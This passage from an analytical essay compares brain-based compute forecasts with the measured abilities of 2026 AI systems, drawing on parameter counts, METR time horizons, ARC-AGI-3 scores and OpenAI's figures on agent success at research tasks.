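Alexander thinks Cotra was right about the main thing, because progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation and from better methods whose benefit can be measured as computation saved, without the new kind of AI that Yudkowsky expected to upset such forecasts. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* disagrees, pointing to models that use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer. This let GPT-5 improve a great deal with probably no more than ten times GPT-4's training computation, whereas each earlier generation had used about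 a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter on the post replied that the effect is limited, because long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

Both sides can be partly right. Extra thinking time is a use of computation, as Alexander would say, but it also lets a network feed its results back into itself, which a labeller with a thousand times the parameters could not do.

According to the post, multiplying five guesses that are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, typically gives a result that is off by less than a factor of five. But one guess about a quantity that is irrelevant or doesn't exist can ruin the forecast, even if the guess looks reasonable. The task coverage f in the formula for the scale factor may be such a quantity.

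Some forecasters no longer use the brain to estimate how much computation is needed. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the original AI Futures Model used measurements by METR to estimate how much computation an automated programmer would need. METR is an organisation that tests how long a programming task AI systems can complete. The forecasters still have to extrapolate from its measurements to systems that nobody has built.

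## What today's systems of that size can and cannot do

Companies have already built AI systems a thousand times larger than well-known image networks, so we can see what systems of that size can do. But none of them is an enlarged image network, so they are limited evidence about whether one could match the human brain.

### How large they are

Mistral Large 4, a model for text and pictures, has 1.05 trillion parameters, about 1,180 times as many as the original Stable Diffusion. The French company Mistral (2026) dates the model to 5 November 2026.

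Only 52 billion of those parameters are active at once, which is 58 times Stable Diffusion's total. The model is a "mixture of experts", which contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. The inactive parameters still add to what the model can store, but not to the computation.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, so Mistral Large 4 uses roughly 10^11 FLOP per token, not counting the work of relating each token to earlier ones. CoAtNet-7 uses 25 times as much to label one picture.

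The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was for xAI's language model Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Such figures are often rough. For example, Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the company's remark that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which gave a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

| Measure | Image network | Current system | Ratio |
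|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | Stable Diffusion, 890 million | Mistral Large 4, 1.05 trillion | 1,180 |
| Active parameters | Stable Diffusion, 890 million | Mistral Large 4, 52 billion | 58 |
| Running, in FLOP/s | EfficientNet-B2, 10^10 | Mistral Large 4 at 100 tokens a second, 10^13 | 1,000 |
| Running, in FLOP/s | CoAtNet-7, 2.6 × 10^13 | Mistral Large 4 at 100 tokens a second, 10^13 | 0.4 |
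| Training, in FLOP | CoAtNet-7, 2 × 10^23 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 2,500 |
| Training, in FLOP | ViT-22B, 4 × 10^23 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 1,250 |

Total parameters and the amount of training have both grown a thousandfold. Whether the computation needed to run a system has grown as much depends on which image classifier is used for comparison.

Very little of the growth went into vision. The part of Mistral Large 4 that turns pictures into numbers has 1.6 billion parameters, less than twice as many as Stable Diffusion and about 0.15% of the model's total.

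The best test results come from other models, made by OpenAI and Anthropic. Those models are presumably also very large, but the comparison uses the sizes of one group of systems and the abilities of another.

### Mathematics and long programming tasks

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI compiled. Two months later, thezvi reported in the newsletter *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function closely related to the prime numbers. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the report is right, Claude helped prove a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years.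 Because the credit is shared, the result doesn't show what Claude could have done alone.

For programming, METR records how long people take over each task and then gives the same tasks to a model. The version of the test that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more. A curve of this kind describes how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

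p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%.

The horizon has grown faster than informed people expected. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra expected it to reach about 24 by the end of the year, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 in February. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles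 about every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, and Cotra had given only about a one in five chance that the horizon would exceed that.

The individual horizons are very uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving little evidence of where its limit was (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on the human completion times, some of which are guesses. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves.

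The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

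And success half the time is a low standard for most jobs. If b is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon completes ten-hour tasks 80% of the time, and to be right 99% of the time it would have to stick to tasks of about 24 minutes. (The value of b is only an illustration, and the far end of a fitted curve deserves little trust.)

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test made up of turn-based games that have no instructions and require no language or outside knowledge. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. The score depends on both finishing and taking few actions.

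To set the human standard, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games, though this doesn't mean each person solved every game they tried.

When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder reported at the time that Claude Opus 4.6 could score 97.1% on a game when people had written a harness for that game by hand. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. The same approach scored 0% on an unfamiliar game.

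By September the picture was completely different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results with two general-purpose harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through before it acts:

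| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain.

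The table bears on the thousandfold argument because both columns show the same network, Astra, so size cannot explain the difference in scores. At low effort, better memory between moves raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. OpenAI had seen a smaller effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A system can therefore have a large enough network for a task and still fail because of how it stores what it has worked out.

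Astra's notes also give some idea of how it plays, which has little in common with labelling a photograph. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules of the game and its next moves in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up as it went along.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with.

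### Ordinary work and judgement

Programming tests and games have clear, checkable goals. Figures from inside AI companies give a better idea of how models do on messier work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report from November 2026, estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. An agent is a model that uses tools and carries out many steps by itself. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's test suggests that agents succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a person a working week, but OpenAI's agents reach about that rate on tasks roughly a tenth to a twentieth as long.

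The rate also depends heavily on the kind of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

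Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks these data show that the usual charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. By his calculation, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers who set ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

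Part of that gap may come from whose working times were used. METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, the unexplained gap at OpenAI could be as small as threefold. Naam's doubts about extrapolating the charts still seem reasonable, since neither the size of the gap nor its cause is settled.

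METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

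One likely reason is how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when its output passes a check, and this has worked very well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the output. It is much harder to use when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction.

Newer models don't improve evenly either. In *AI #197*, on 4 December 2026, thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and judged that it was intelligent but had become less useful in many ways. He was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's impression, but it fits the unevenness in OpenAI's own figures.

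### Lasting skills and physical ones

Astra does better than most people on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how quickly a player learns a game. The test doesn't measure how long the learning lasts. Both harnesses carry information forward within a game, as notes or saved reasoning, but the network's parameters don't change. A person who learns a game on Monday will usually play it better on Friday and may get better at similar games too. To test whether the model learns in this lasting way, researchers would have to retest it later without its notes, or see whether a long series of games made it better at new ones.

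All of these tests also take place on a computer. A system can prove a theorem, write a program or finish a game without knowing how hard to grip a cup. A comparison with the whole brain must include physical skill, because much of the brain's tissue, including much of the cerebellum, helps to control movement. High scores in mathematics are almost no evidence of whether a machine could control movement too, or how much computing it would need to do so.

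### What their abilities say about size

The wide abilities of large systems are good evidence that neural networks can do more than recognise patterns in pictures. They are much weaker evidence that an image network would gain those abilities if it grew, because engineers changed the design, training data and objective as well as the size, and gave the models tools and ways to keep notes.

Among older systems, the language model GPT-3 took no more computation to train than the image network ViT-22B. GPT-3 could write a passable essay, translate a paragraph and answer questions on thousands of subjects, while ViT-22B can do none of these. The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-3 had about eight times as many parameters. But the two took similar amounts of computation to train, so most of the difference in their abilities probably comes from what each network learned to predict.

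The same difficulty arises among language models. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up by October 2026 to AI helping researchers. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up. Even if METR is right about why progress sped up, steady growth in computation could still account for much of the progress before and since.

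A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a third of that total, and Grok 4's took about 500 times the total. Machines therefore began to show wide abilities at around the scale that a comparison with the brain would suggest, which gives some support to brain-based compute budgets. This is close to Alexander's view that brain-based forecasts were right to focus on computation.

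The compute needed to run these systems supports the same conclusion, and even suggests that the budgets are generous. At a talking speed of about five tokens a second, Mistral Large 4 uses roughly 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, which is 2,000 times less than the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought was probably enough for everything the brain does. This doesn't show that his figure is too high, because the model can't do everything the brain does, but it does show that a machine can hold a conversation with far less compute.

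This support is weaker than it looks, because the published estimates that start from one part of the brain range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Almost any useful system would come within a few factors of ten of one of them. The comparison also changes if we use parameters instead. Mistral Large 4 has between a hundredth and a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and I know of no sensible way to work out what a system with even a hundredth as many should be able to do.

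Other people think that no ratio to the brain predicted what these systems can do. A calculation from the visual cortex gives a single number, and nobody could have predicted from it that models would reach the frontier of mathematical research while METR's staff still found the models' ideas for new tests useless. The pattern makes more sense as a result of training, since the models are strongest where a computer can check the answer.

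These two views are compatible up to a point. Computation may limit how much a system can learn, while its data and objective determine what it learns. They differ on whether the remaining gaps will close as companies continue on the same path. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% in six months with the same kind of harness, and success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. It would have been a mistake in March to treat either gap as permanent. But nobody has found a way to check for good judgement that works as well as a compiler does for code, and a larger network would not provide one.
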